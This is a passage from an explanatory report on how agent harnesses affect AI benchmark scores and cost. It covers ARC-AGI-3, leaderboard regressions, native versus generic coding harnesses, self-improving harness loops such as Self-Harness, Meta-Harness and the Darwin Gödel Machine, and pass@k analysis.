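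In the Standard harness, raising the effort from low to max added 45 points. In the Provider Adapter harness it added less than one, partly because the score was already close to the maximum. The gain was probably larger in the Standard harness because a model with plenty of time to reason can reconstruct on each turn what it worked out before, while a model that keeps its reasoning doesn't need to. Astra also scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort, as the bottom row shows. With private reasoning switched off, it may have done more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, though nobody seems to have tested this.

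The model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when the benchmark appeared, scored 0.5 percent on the official test, and GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 percent. Astra reached 62.7 percent without retained reasoning, partly because it wrote unusually good notes that made up for some of the memory its harness lacked. It wrote them in a compact shorthand of its own, recording where objects were, which controls moved them and what to do next.

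### NVIDIA's 100 percent and the official 30

NVIDIA reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got a perfect score on the 25 public games with NVIDIA's research harness, Agentic Variation Operators (AVO). The model completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. AVO keeps a lasting record of earlier attempts and their results. A supervisor component detects long unproductive stretches and steers the agent towards other strategies.

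In the subtitle of its article, NVIDIA credits the project with taking Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%", but it later warns readers not to treat the difference as a measure of AVO's contribution. NVIDIA is right to warn them, and the subtitle is misleading. The official figure, from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), is 30.2 percent at high reasoning effort, the only setting the foundation had time to test. NVIDIA used a different setting.

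The games were also different, since official scores come from the semi-private set. It isn't clear which set is easier. The foundation's April paper describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, while its current rules, ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, describe the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Developers can also adjust a system to games they can see. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves. NVIDIA's agent had to discover the rules by playing, so its result means much more than a replay, but a perfect public score is still weak evidence of how well a system would play unfamiliar games.

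Opus 5 also completed all 183 levels with another harness, VISTA, in 7,542 actions, so it did not need AVO to finish them. AVO used about 12 percent fewer actions, but the two harnesses differed in too many ways to say why. For example, VISTA's main version showed the model a picture of the grid, while AVO gave it the grid as text.

The best reason to think AVO is a general improvement is that it helps with two kinds of work, so it is probably more than a set of tricks for one benchmark. NVIDIA first used it to speed up low-level programs for graphics chips. In one project the agent ran for seven days, tried more than 500 directions and produced 40 versions of a program. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept the same agent and changed the task's tools and method of evaluation.

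Hand-built harnesses can be much less reliable. Before the benchmark's release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then ran them on the rest of the public set. On a variant of the game TR87, one of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. On another game, BP35, the same model scored 0 percent with and without the harness.

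The foundation concluded that gains from such harnesses on games their designers have seen do not carry over to new games. The example doesn't quite show this, because neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the paper lists as the designers' targets. The harness may have transferred very well to one new game and not at all to another. Either way, an average over a few games would not reliably predict how much the harness would help on the next one. The success on TR87 also showed that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and give its answers in the required form, so its score of zero without the harness must have had another cause.

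### Why ARC Prize publishes two scores

In April 2026 the foundation planned to keep all harness work off its official leaderboard and collect it on a separate community leaderboard for self-reported results. After testing Astra, it decided to publish both a Standard and a Provider Adapter score, clearly labeled.

The Standard score compares models from different companies when all of them use the same minimal interface. The foundation also considers this a fair demand on very advanced systems, since it believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer gets, because it measures the model with the context features its developer built for it.

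An identical interface still disadvantages some models more than others. A model whose training relied on retained reasoning loses more in the Standard harness than one that learned to keep thorough notes. If one company's model beats another's on the Provider Adapter score, the cause may be the model or the company's way of managing context, and outsiders can't inspect the reasoning that passes between turns.

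The scores are also hard to compare with people's. The foundation ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code, and Astra built maze solvers, planners and small libraries for particular games. The foundation treats those results as the combined performance of model and tools, since its human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad. But the testers did remember what they had just been thinking, so in that respect the harness that retains reasoning is closer to the human test than the one that doesn't.

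The two scores fit the dispositional account of capability fairly well. Astra's ability to play these games depends on conditions that the foundation now states. Under the April policy, the official leaderboard would have shown only Astra's 62.7 percent, even though the same weights could score almost perfectly with features already on sale.

### Eighteen models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

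ARC-AGI-3 might be unusual, but the Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers a wider range of tasks. It records the accuracy and cost of agents on tests of programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. It usually runs a model both in a specialist harness made for the test and in a generalist harness that acts by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues used its records of 18 models to ask whether the choice of model or harness explains more of the variation in scores.

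They began by converting each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 94 to 95 percent counts almost five times as much as a rise from 50 to 51. They then fitted an equation that predicts performance from the test and the price alone:

logit(p) = test effect + b × log(price)

The equation explained about half the variation, with an adjusted R² of 0.519. (R² is the share of variation explained, and the adjusted version penalizes extra terms.) They then refitted the equation twice, once with a term added for each model and once with a term for each harness instead. Adding the harness terms improved the fit more than adding the model terms.

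It makes sense to estimate the test effects first, because most specialist harnesses appear on only one test, and a harness used on an easy test would otherwise seem excellent. But the method still gives harnesses an advantage, because a specialist harness's term only has to fit one test, while a model's term has to fit that model's results on every test where it appears. A model that is very good at programming and poor at browsing will look unremarkable on average. Price may also account for some of the difference between models, since better models tend to cost more. The result is therefore about performance at a given price, and it doesn't mean that replacing a strong model with a weak one would matter less than replacing the harness.

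The result also depends on which models were sampled. All 18 were near the frontier when their developers released them. If the leaderboard had included models from five years earlier, the choice of model would almost certainly have explained far more of the variation in scores.

The effects on cost are easier to interpret. In the most extreme cases, switching from the generalist harness to a specialist one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so this saving equals roughly two years of price declines.

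Most specialist harnesses also raised accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens. On a test of data-driven science, a harness that has the model debug its own programs made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, a harness designed for online research helped some models and hurt others. The ranking of the models on GAIA changed so much that two models picked at random had only a 58 percent chance of staying in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the ranking barely changed.

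Gundlach and colleagues call the work a first pass and had Claude Opus carry out and check the analysis under their direction. They compared most harnesses with one generalist harness, and point out that a weaker baseline, such as one without tools, would have made the others look far better. The specialist harnesses may also be too closely fitted to their own tests to help elsewhere. The data also don't show whether a gain came from a harness's tools, memory, prompts or repeated attempts.

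Their advice to people who run leaderboards is similar to the foundation's solution. Testers should stick to the harness people will use if they want to predict performance in ordinary use. If they want to find the most a model can do, they should try several harnesses and report the best score.

### Native and generic harnesses for programming

Claude Code, the harness Anthropic makes for its own Claude models, did exceptionally well in that data. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a company may gain an advantage by training a model inside the harness it will sell, though their data can't confirm this. If they are right, a model should do worse in a generic harness that works with any model than in the native harness it was trained in.

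In November 2026 the finance-software company Ramp published such a comparison for programming tasks, using a generic harness that gave models only a command line. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) lists the largest and smallest losses beside each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Intelligence index | Native harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
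|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

The two models with the highest index scores here lost almost nothing in the generic harness, and one scored higher there. Across 13 models, micjm found that stronger ones tended to lose less, but general strength accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in losses (R² = 0.304). Terra and Muse Wonder, for example, have nearly the same index score, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost less than one. If there were no real relationship between strength and loss, a trend this strong would turn up about one time in 20.

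Even losses of this size can change a ranking. Terra beat Opus 5.5 by 2.6 points when each ran in its native harness, but trailed it by 10.6 points when both ran in the generic one. A buyer choosing between them would need to know which harness the model will run in.

Some earlier results are similar. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared OpenAI's models in OpenAI's own harness and in one that offers only a command line. OpenAI's harness gave GPT-5 a 25 percent advantage, but gave the later GPT-5.4 only a 4 percent advantage. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 percent with only the command line, slightly above the 53.4 percent that Anthropic had reported.

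A more careful experiment found no overall advantage for native harnesses. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran the same 80 private programming tasks in each model's native harness and in a generic one. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8 percent in Anthropic's harness and 50.0 percent in the generic one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6 percent in OpenAI's harness and 54.4 percent in the same generic one. With only 80 tasks, the data are still consistent with a native advantage of about 7 points for either model.

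The average for Opus 4.8 also combined two opposite effects. Its native harness did 9 points worse on 61 tasks that involved repairing existing software, and almost 24 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, so a new experiment would have to confirm the pattern. If it does, the better harness for a model will often depend on the type of task.

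Other comparisons found similarly small differences in success. *Does your harness*, from the Belgian research centre imec, tested three harnesses without customising them, using two models, and every combination solved between 44 and 53 percent of the tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses running the same model. Each harness also had its own typical way of failing, such as running out of turns or sitting idle until time ran out, and the same failures appeared with both models in the study, which is good evidence that they came from the harnesses.

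These differences look small compared with the 36 to 80 points on ARC-AGI-3, but the programming harnesses also differ less from one another. Nearly all of them let the model run commands and keep a usable record of its work. The files the model edits also serve as memory, because a half-finished repair is still there on the next step. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model's conclusions about the rules exist only in its reasoning and notes, and the Standard harness deletes the reasoning.

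This may also be why the strongest models lose so little in Ramp's generic harness. A model can write a search command if it lacks a search tool, or a script if it lacks a test runner. But it can't recover deleted reasoning except by redoing the work. Astra, a very strong model, still lost 36 points at its maximum effort. The size of a harness effect therefore depends heavily on how poor the worse harness is and whether the model can replace what is missing.

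In programming, the choice of harness affects cost much more than success rate. The study that found differences of 0 to 8 points in success also found that one harness could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* tested Claude Opus 5 in four harnesses on 65 tasks from the data company's own software. Success rates were about the same, and an internal version of Snowflake's own harness was the cheapest, though the company was judging its own product.

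For someone with a fixed budget, an agent can do more in a cheaper harness. If a solved task costs $1 in one harness and $40 in another, $200 pays for 200 solved tasks in the first and five in the second, even though both agents might get the same score on a benchmark that ignores cost.

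## How AI agents rewrite their own harnesses

Engineers usually improve a harness by reading failed runs, working out what went wrong and changing a prompt or a tool. Language models can now do much of this work, even on the harness they run in. The weights stay fixed, so any gain is leverage. If each improved harness also made the agent better at finding the next improvement, the gains could compound without anyone training a model. In experiments so far, the gains are often large, but in most cases they level off.

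### The improvement loop

The loop needs a model, a starting harness, tasks with an automatic grader, and a proposer, which is the model or agent that writes the edits.

```
given: model M (weights FIXED), harness H, tasks, grader

repeat for a set number of rounds:
    run M in H on the tasks, saving traces and grades
    group the failures by cause
    have the proposer write several edits to H
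    for each edit:
        run M in the edited harness on the tasks
        keep the edit if it passes the acceptance rule
        otherwise reject it
    H = H with the kept edits merged in

return H
```

A trace is the full record of a run, including what the model received, what it wrote, which commands it ran and what they returned. It often shows where a failed run went wrong, which the grade alone does not. Grouping the failures helps the proposer look for a recurring cause instead of patching the harness to fix one unlucky run.

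The testing step is necessary because many sensible-looking edits make the agent worse. It also takes the most compute, since testing four edits on 64 tasks, with two attempts at each, requires 512 runs of the agent. Rejecting a bad edit takes no further work because the old harness is still on disk. Ren and colleagues say that changing the harness is typically faster and easier to reverse than changing the model.

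### Self-Harness: one model does the tasks and writes the edits

In Self-Harness, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, the same model attempts the tasks and proposes changes to the harness. It starts with a short prompt, basic file and command-line tools, and a file that marks which parts of the harness it may change. Those parts include the opening instructions, the advice on checking work and the rules for stopping a run that is making no progress.

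The system sorts failures by why the grader rejected the run, what the agent did that led to the rejection, and how directly that behaviour caused the failure. For example, two runs may both time out, one because the agent kept exploring files and the other because it waited for a huge download. They go into separate groups because they need different repairs. The system then gives the model the groups, the behaviour worth preserving and a summary of earlier edits. The model writes several different proposals, each of which should change as little as possible.

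The system tests every proposal on two sets of tasks. The proposer sees evidence from the held-in set but never from the held-out set. If Δ_in and Δ_out are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, the system accepts an edit only when

Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0.

The rule rejects any edit that lowers the score on either set, even if the edit gains five passes on one set and loses only one on the other. But an edit with no effect has about an even chance of avoiding a lower score on each set, so roughly a quarter of such edits would be accepted by luck.

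One of MiniMax M2.5's edits to its own harness dealt with runs that kept repeating a failed approach. The edit switched on a tool-use limit that was off in the starting harness and set it to 50 tool messages. When the model reaches the limit, it receives an instruction to stop repeating the failed approach, summarise what it has found, take the smallest remaining step and run one check.

This, together with an edit about creating output files early, changed how the agent worked. One task was to count the tokens in part of a dataset. In the original harness, the agent explored the data at length and ended without writing an answer file. In the edited harness, it found the relevant part, counted the tokens, wrote the file and read it back.

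The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work on a computer's command line. On the held-out set of 21 tasks, each attempted twice, MiniMax M2.5 went from 17 passes in 42 attempts to 26, or from 40.5 to 61.9 percent. On the larger held-in set, its pass rate rose only from 43.0 to 50.0 percent. The edits are unlikely to have helped more on tasks whose failures the model never saw, so chance probably accounts for some of the difference between the two gains.

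Scores on the held-out tasks were also used to decide which edits to keep, so the tasks were not strictly held out for a final test. This rule made a fall in the held-out score unlikely. How much such selection inflates results belongs in the comparison of real gains with overfitting.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks, and the final harness scored higher in all nine combinations. The overall gains ranged from 3.5 points, for GLM-5 on software repair, to 40.6 points, for the same model on AppWorld, where an agent works across several simulated apps. The edits differed between models. Qwen3.5 added a rule against repeating a failed command with the same settings, while GLM-5 added instructions to make newly installed tools available in later command-line sessions.

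Self-Harness comes close to the difficult case for Chollet's argument, in which very little of the improvement comes from outside. People designed the loop, chose the editable parts and supplied reliable graders, but a model with fixed weights wrote the edits to its own harness, without an engineer or a stronger model writing any of them.

### Meta-Harness: a separate agent searches over code

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, to edit the harness. The agent can rewrite the whole harness, a single Python program, and can start from any earlier version. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

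The coding agent has access to a folder containing the code, scores and traces of every harness tried so far. One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far more than a model can read at once, so the agent searches the folder as a programmer would. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round.

Access to traces made a large difference when the team ran the search on text classification, such as predicting a criminal charge from a case description. When the coding agent saw only code and scores, the best harness it found got 41.3 percent of the search examples right. That figure was 38.7 percent when the agent also saw written summaries of the runs, and 56.7 percent when it saw the full traces. The summaries probably left out the details that would have explained the failures.

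In one search on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent tried two changes that each combined a structural repair with the same new prompt, and both lowered the score. It guessed that the prompt caused the drop and tested the structural repairs without it. It later made a safer change that added to the harness without altering what already worked, and this produced the best harness of the run. That harness scored 76.4 percent with Opus 4.6, against 74.7 percent for a strong hand-built harness. Because the search and the final evaluation used the same 89 tasks, the result is weak evidence of how the harness would perform on new ones.

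In a mathematics experiment, the search produced a method for finding useful worked solutions in a collection of more than 500,000. On 200 unseen olympiad-level problems, the method raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which had played no part in the search. A standard keyword search through the same collection raised accuracy by 3.4 points, so most of the benefit came from having worked solutions to look at.

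In most of the Meta-Harness experiments, a stronger agent improved a weaker one, which is how Zhang and colleagues present the work. But in the Terminal-Bench search with Opus 4.6, the same model wrote the harness and did the tasks. It improved that harness while running in a separate one, Claude Code, which stayed the same.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an archive of agents

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. It also keeps many variants of the agent, an idea borrowed from evolution.

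The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one coding agent that has a command line and a simple file editor. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Any agent can be picked, but those with higher scores or fewer offspring are more likely to be. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores lower than its parent.

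Self-Harness would reject a change that lowered the score. The archive keeps such a change because a later one may build on it. This helped in the main experiment, where two ancestors of the best final agent scored worse than their own parents. In a version without the archive, where every new change built on the latest agent, a single bad change made further progress harder.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. The agents had learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace specific text without rewriting the whole file. They had also begun to make several attempts and have a model choose the best one, which uses extra computation.

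The changes also helped on benchmarks other than the one that produced them. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, a test of programming in several languages, while the starting agent scored 14.2 percent. An agent evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 percent, 4.5 points above the starting agent.

### Writing good edits and profiting from them

An improvement loop uses a model both to write edits to the harness and to do tasks in the edited harness. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, measured these abilities separately. They first varied the model writing the edits while keeping the models doing the tasks fixed, and then did the reverse. The edits were mostly "skills", which are written procedures that an agent can load when it needs them. They scored each task before the model writing the edits received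 any evidence from it, so a skill could not store the answer to the task it was tested on.

The strength of the model writing the harness changes made little difference. Across seven models, the gap between the best and worst writer was at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest average gain on SkillsBench, a test of specialised procedures: 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one SkillsBench task, Opus 4.6 kept leaving out a step that filtered the data. A skill written by either Qwen3.5-9B or Opus 4.6 fixed this, and both skills prescribed the same sequence of steps.

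Models varied much more in their ability to benefit from edits. The table gives each model's pass rate before any edits and, in brackets, its largest gain in points with any of three writers. MCP-Atlas tests the use of online tools.

| Model doing the tasks | SkillsBench | MCP-Atlas | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.6% (+5.8) | 61.0% (+3.6) | 74.2% (+2.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.4% (+3.5) | 54.0% (+3.2) | 73.2% (+2.8) |
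| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.8% (+15.1) | 42.4% (+3.6) | 66.0% (+2.4) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% (+7.0) | 28.0% (+7.0) | 26.2% (+15.8) |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.7% (+1.1) | 25.0% (+4.3) | 20.7% (+19.3) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% (+5.8) | 3.6% (+1.0) | 3.6% (+4.4) |

A mid-strength model gained the most on each benchmark, though it was a different model each time. Results were less consistent among the weaker models. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B gained as much as Opus 4.6, while the much larger Qwen3-235B gained the least of all. The evidence is therefore stronger for a peak in the middle than for any smooth curve across the models.

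Strong models gain less partly because they have fewer failures left to fix, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. On SWE-bench, the edits closed about 24 percent of the gap between Qwen3-235B's score and a perfect score, but only 10 percent of the gap for Opus 4.6. The tasks Opus still fails may be harder, or Opus may already do most of what the skills recommend.

Weak models have plenty of room to improve but often fail to use the help they are given. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25 percent of its runs, compared with 96 percent for Opus 4.6. In one run it identified the right skill but put the request to load it inside a larger command, which the system rejected. When Qwen3-32B did load a skill, it followed the guidance 14 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for Opus, as judged by a language model. It also strayed further from the guidance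 as a run went on. In one task it treated the procedure as a finished script and gave up when the first attempt failed, although the skill listed alternatives.

These results partly support the claim that the model contains all the intelligence and the harness only makes it useful. The ability to follow a procedure depends heavily on the weights, and the model doing the tasks mattered much more than the writer. In Lin and colleagues' comparison of three models, the strongest with its worst writer still beat the weakest with its best writer by at least 18.6 points on every benchmark.

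But the claim leaves out what an agent learns from its own attempts. Opus left out a step when it worked without the skill, but it could write that step into a skill after seeing evidence from earlier runs. Any model that can follow the written step then benefits from it. Intelligence, in the narrow sense used here, is still entirely in the weights by definition, and the weights supply the ability to learn the lesson and use it. But the lesson itself is useful knowledge stored in the harness.

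The finding that weak models write equally good edits may also apply only to fairly small edits. Lin and colleagues had models write skills, prompts and notes. The editor in Meta-Harness had to search enormous logs and rewrite a working program, which Lee, Nair and colleagues think became practical only after coding agents improved greatly around early 2026. A small model may be able to write a short procedure but not redesign a whole harness.

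### Whether the loop compounds

An agent that rewrites its own harness can raise its scores for many rounds without the gains compounding. The gains compound only if a better harness also makes the agent better at improving harnesses. As in the arithmetic about Engelbart's tools, the pace holds steady only if each improvement leads to another at least as large.

*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for improving a harness that is a written plan for a team of agents. The plan sets out each agent's role, what it passes to the others and the order of work. After each run, a language model compares the result with the previous one and picks the better of the two. Another model uses the history of these comparisons to rewrite the plan. Each round needs only one new run and one comparison per task.

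The team tested the loop on 30 machine-learning research tasks. After two revisions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its "high" reasoning setting beat the same model at its maximum setting on 20 of the 30, at slightly lower cost. But the gains levelled off after two to four rounds, and they didn't consistently bring Sonnet up to the level of the stronger Claude Opus 4.7. The plans also changed less with each round. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two texts have essentially the same meaning, the first revision scored 0.82 against the original plan, and the next three scored 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 against the version before.

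A much longer search ended in a similar way. Seyoum and Mittur (2026), in *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification*, used 12 tasks from NVIDIA in which an agent must find the cause of a failure in a chip design. They planned 300 generations of ten new harnesses each but stopped after 72 generations because they saw no further meaningful gains. By then, MiniMax M3 solved five tasks, up from one. In another search, the best accepted harness solved three tasks by round 8 and still solved three at round 99.

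Together, the harnesses tried in that second search solved 10 of the 12 tasks, so useful ideas had not run out, but no single harness solved more than four. Seyoum and Mittur found the same difficulty in a third experiment, with the model Kimi K3. A later harness kept the rules of an earlier one and added more, making its prompt 47 percent longer. It solved two tasks that the earlier harness had never solved, but failed one that the earlier harness could solve.

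The rule for accepting new harnesses may have made the plateau worse. In the 72-generation search, a new harness was accepted only if it solved every task the current one had solved, plus at least one more, with one attempt per task. If the current harness has solved five tasks and a new one has a 70 percent chance of solving each of them, the new one will solve all five only about 17 percent of the time, even if it is much better at the other seven tasks.

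A more basic reason these plateaus don't settle the question is that the editor stayed the same in both studies. A separate model rewrote the plans for Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the harnesses for MiniMax M3. Neither editor worked in the harness it was improving, so a better harness could not make it a better editor. These experiments show that a fixed editor runs out of improvements it can find, which is less surprising than if a self-improving editor did.

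The Darwin Gödel Machine is a more direct test, because each agent edits its own code with its own tools. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared it with a version in which the original agent did all the editing. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, while the agents that edited themselves kept improving. This comparison is the best evidence here that a better harness can help produce further improvements with the same weights.

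The experiment still falls well short of showing that self-improvement accelerates. The original agent could view and replace only entire files, so a better file editor may have given later agents a large advantage that further changes need not match. The system also couldn't change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. The run ended after 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, and the paper leaves open whether a longer run would have continued to improve.

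*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, studied agents that see each task only once and carry lessons forward in a written playbook. Hu gave the component that writes the playbook its own lasting memory so that it could get better at the job. Neither of the two versions Hu tested reliably beat the ordinary method. With a smaller model, the component with a memory wrote a much longer playbook and the agent did worse.

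Hu also tried the ordinary method on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied test of tool use, and found no consistent benefit over agents that did not adapt. An audit of 74 tasks that agents often failed found benchmark-related faults in all of them, and agent mistakes as well in 35. An agent that tries to learn from such failures may change behavior that was already correct.

The two results may differ because the Darwin Gödel Machine could test each new agent on the same tasks as before, and those tasks involved changing code, the same skill that self-editing requires. Hu's agents met each task only once, so they could not check a lesson by retrying the task. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Hu tested the lasting memory on AppWorld, where the tasks are related and lessons are fairly easy to reuse, and one of the two versions started with a memory built from repeated attempts.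 If repetition and checking matter, compounding is most likely in programming and other work where an agent can repeat tasks and check its results. *Harness^2* (2026) describes an attempt at a harder version, in which the agent works through a stream of tasks without correct answers to learn from, and its lessons also update the harness that does the improving.

### Does a frozen model cap the loop?

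According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), most autonomous self-improvement loops show "rapid asymptotic saturation", meaning they soon approach a limit. The fixed weights are an obvious explanation for loops that change only the harness. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, call it "inherently limited" by the model it runs on.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) states the argument formally. Let W be the fixed weights, and V\*(W) the highest performance that the agent can reach in any harness the model is able to build. If the agent starts at V₀ and gains η₁, η₂ and so on in successive rounds, then

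η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ V\*(W) − V₀.

If the agent starts at 40 and the cap is 85, its future gains can total at most 45 points. A loop that keeps improving the agent must eventually do so by smaller and smaller amounts.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show where the cap is or how soon the loop will approach it. The same inequality holds for any test with a maximum score, even if developers retrain the model every week. The argument is useful in practice only if there is reason to think V\*(W) is close to what current harnesses achieve.

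The usual reply is that better tools and stored knowledge raise the agent's current limit. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* accepts this too. Its example is an agent that writes a script for running software tests in isolation and reuses it in later rounds. The agent can then check repairs it couldn't check before, so it can reach new solutions with the same weights. Freezing the model guarantees an eventual cap, but progress need not be slowing yet.

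Stored experience can have a similar effect. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a record of past successes and failures, with a diagnosis of each. When it gets a new task, it looks up similar cases and adjusts its harness. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench was 80.6 percent, compared with 72.2 percent for the best of four existing harnesses. The harness also raised average success with other models, although it helped on only some of the other benchmarks. The record stayed fixed during testing, so the result shows that experience already collected helps, but not that collecting more would help further.

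For a model that can write and run programs, the cap could be very high. Such a model might write a chess program that plays far better than the model does. The limit would then depend on which programs it can write and test, and its own skill at chess would hardly matter. An agent can also run experiments and save the results, so V\*(W) depends on what the agent can learn from its environment as well as on W.

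But stored knowledge helps only if the model can use it. Qwen3-32B did not use most of the skills available to it, Hu's smaller model did worse with a longer playbook, and Kimi K3 lost some abilities as its instructions grew. Moving rules from the prompt into code would avoid part of this problem, because code can enforce a limit or run a check whether or not the model follows the instruction. The model still has to decide what to try next and judge whether it worked, at least where no automatic grader can.

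Developers often replace a model before anyone finds out how much a better harness could improve its results. The Darwin Gödel Machine found its best harness in a search that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with that harness. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5 percent with the same harness and 19 percent with the original one.

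## More reliable success or newly solvable tasks

An agent whose score rises from 40 to 60 may only have become more reliable at tasks it already solved sometimes, which is elicitation. If it now solves tasks it never solved in the old harness, even after many attempts, the gain is expansion. To distinguish the two, researchers run the old and new versions many times on every task and check whether the new one solves any that the old one never did.

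### Estimating pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. With k = 1 it is the ordinary success rate. With a large k it measures coverage, meaning how many tasks are within reach at all. If attempts are independent and the system has probability pᵢ of solving task i on each one, then

pass@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

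Testers don't know pᵢ, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that later studies use. The tester runs each task n times, where n is at least k, counts the c successes, and calculates

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. For example, if 2 of 10 runs succeed, there are 120 ways to choose three runs, and 56 of them include neither success. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53 percent. Using the observed success rate of 20 percent in place of pᵢ would give about 49 percent, and this shortcut underestimates pass@3 on average.

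A new harness can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose the old harness succeeds in 20 percent of attempts at each of ten tasks. The new one succeeds in 90 percent of attempts at six of them and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per task | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 54% |
| 3 | 49% | 60% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 20 | 99% | 60% |

With one attempt per task, the new harness solves almost three times as many tasks as the old one, but with five or more attempts, the old one solves more. The new harness made the agent reliable on six tasks but unable to solve four others. If it had instead made tasks solvable that were impossible in the old harness, without making the agent worse at any others, it would have stayed ahead at every k.

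### Small models with better harnesses, large models without

In October 2026, Kim, Seo and colleagues applied this test to harness optimisation in *Elicitation or Expansion?*. They used Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 5 proposing up to 40 harnesses in each search, and kept the weights of the model doing the tasks fixed. They compared that model in its optimised harness with the same model in the original harness, and with a stronger system in the original harness. The stronger system was either a larger model from the same family or the same model set to reason longer. The second comparison shows what a developer could gain by using a larger model or more reasoning instead of optimising the harness.

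The team loosened the graders so that formatting fixes would not count as gains in ability. On one question about which of two bands formed first, the strict grader accepted only the name "Marcy Playground" and rejected a full sentence giving the same answer. Strict grading put Qwen3-32B below the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and the looser grader reversed the order.

One set of experiments used three classification tasks, in which the model had to name a disease from a description of symptoms (Symptom2Disease), the criminal charges in a legal case (LawBench), or the starting chemicals of a reaction (USPTO). The original harness put randomly chosen labelled examples in the prompt. The optimised harness built a memory from the same pool of examples and retrieved relevant information for each question. The table compares OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in both harnesses with the larger GPT-OSS-120B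 in the original one.

| Task | Attempts | 20B, original harness | 20B, optimised harness | 120B, original harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench | 1 | 18.86% | 44.00% | 27.95% |
| LawBench | 64 | 53.00% | 56.00% | 60.00% |
| USPTO | 1 | 6.25% | 9.64% | 16.94% |
| USPTO | 64 | 28.00% | 32.00% | 35.00% |
| Symptom2Disease | 1 | 82.08% | 84.66% | 85.08% |
| Symptom2Disease | 64 | 95.75% | 94.81% | 95.75% |

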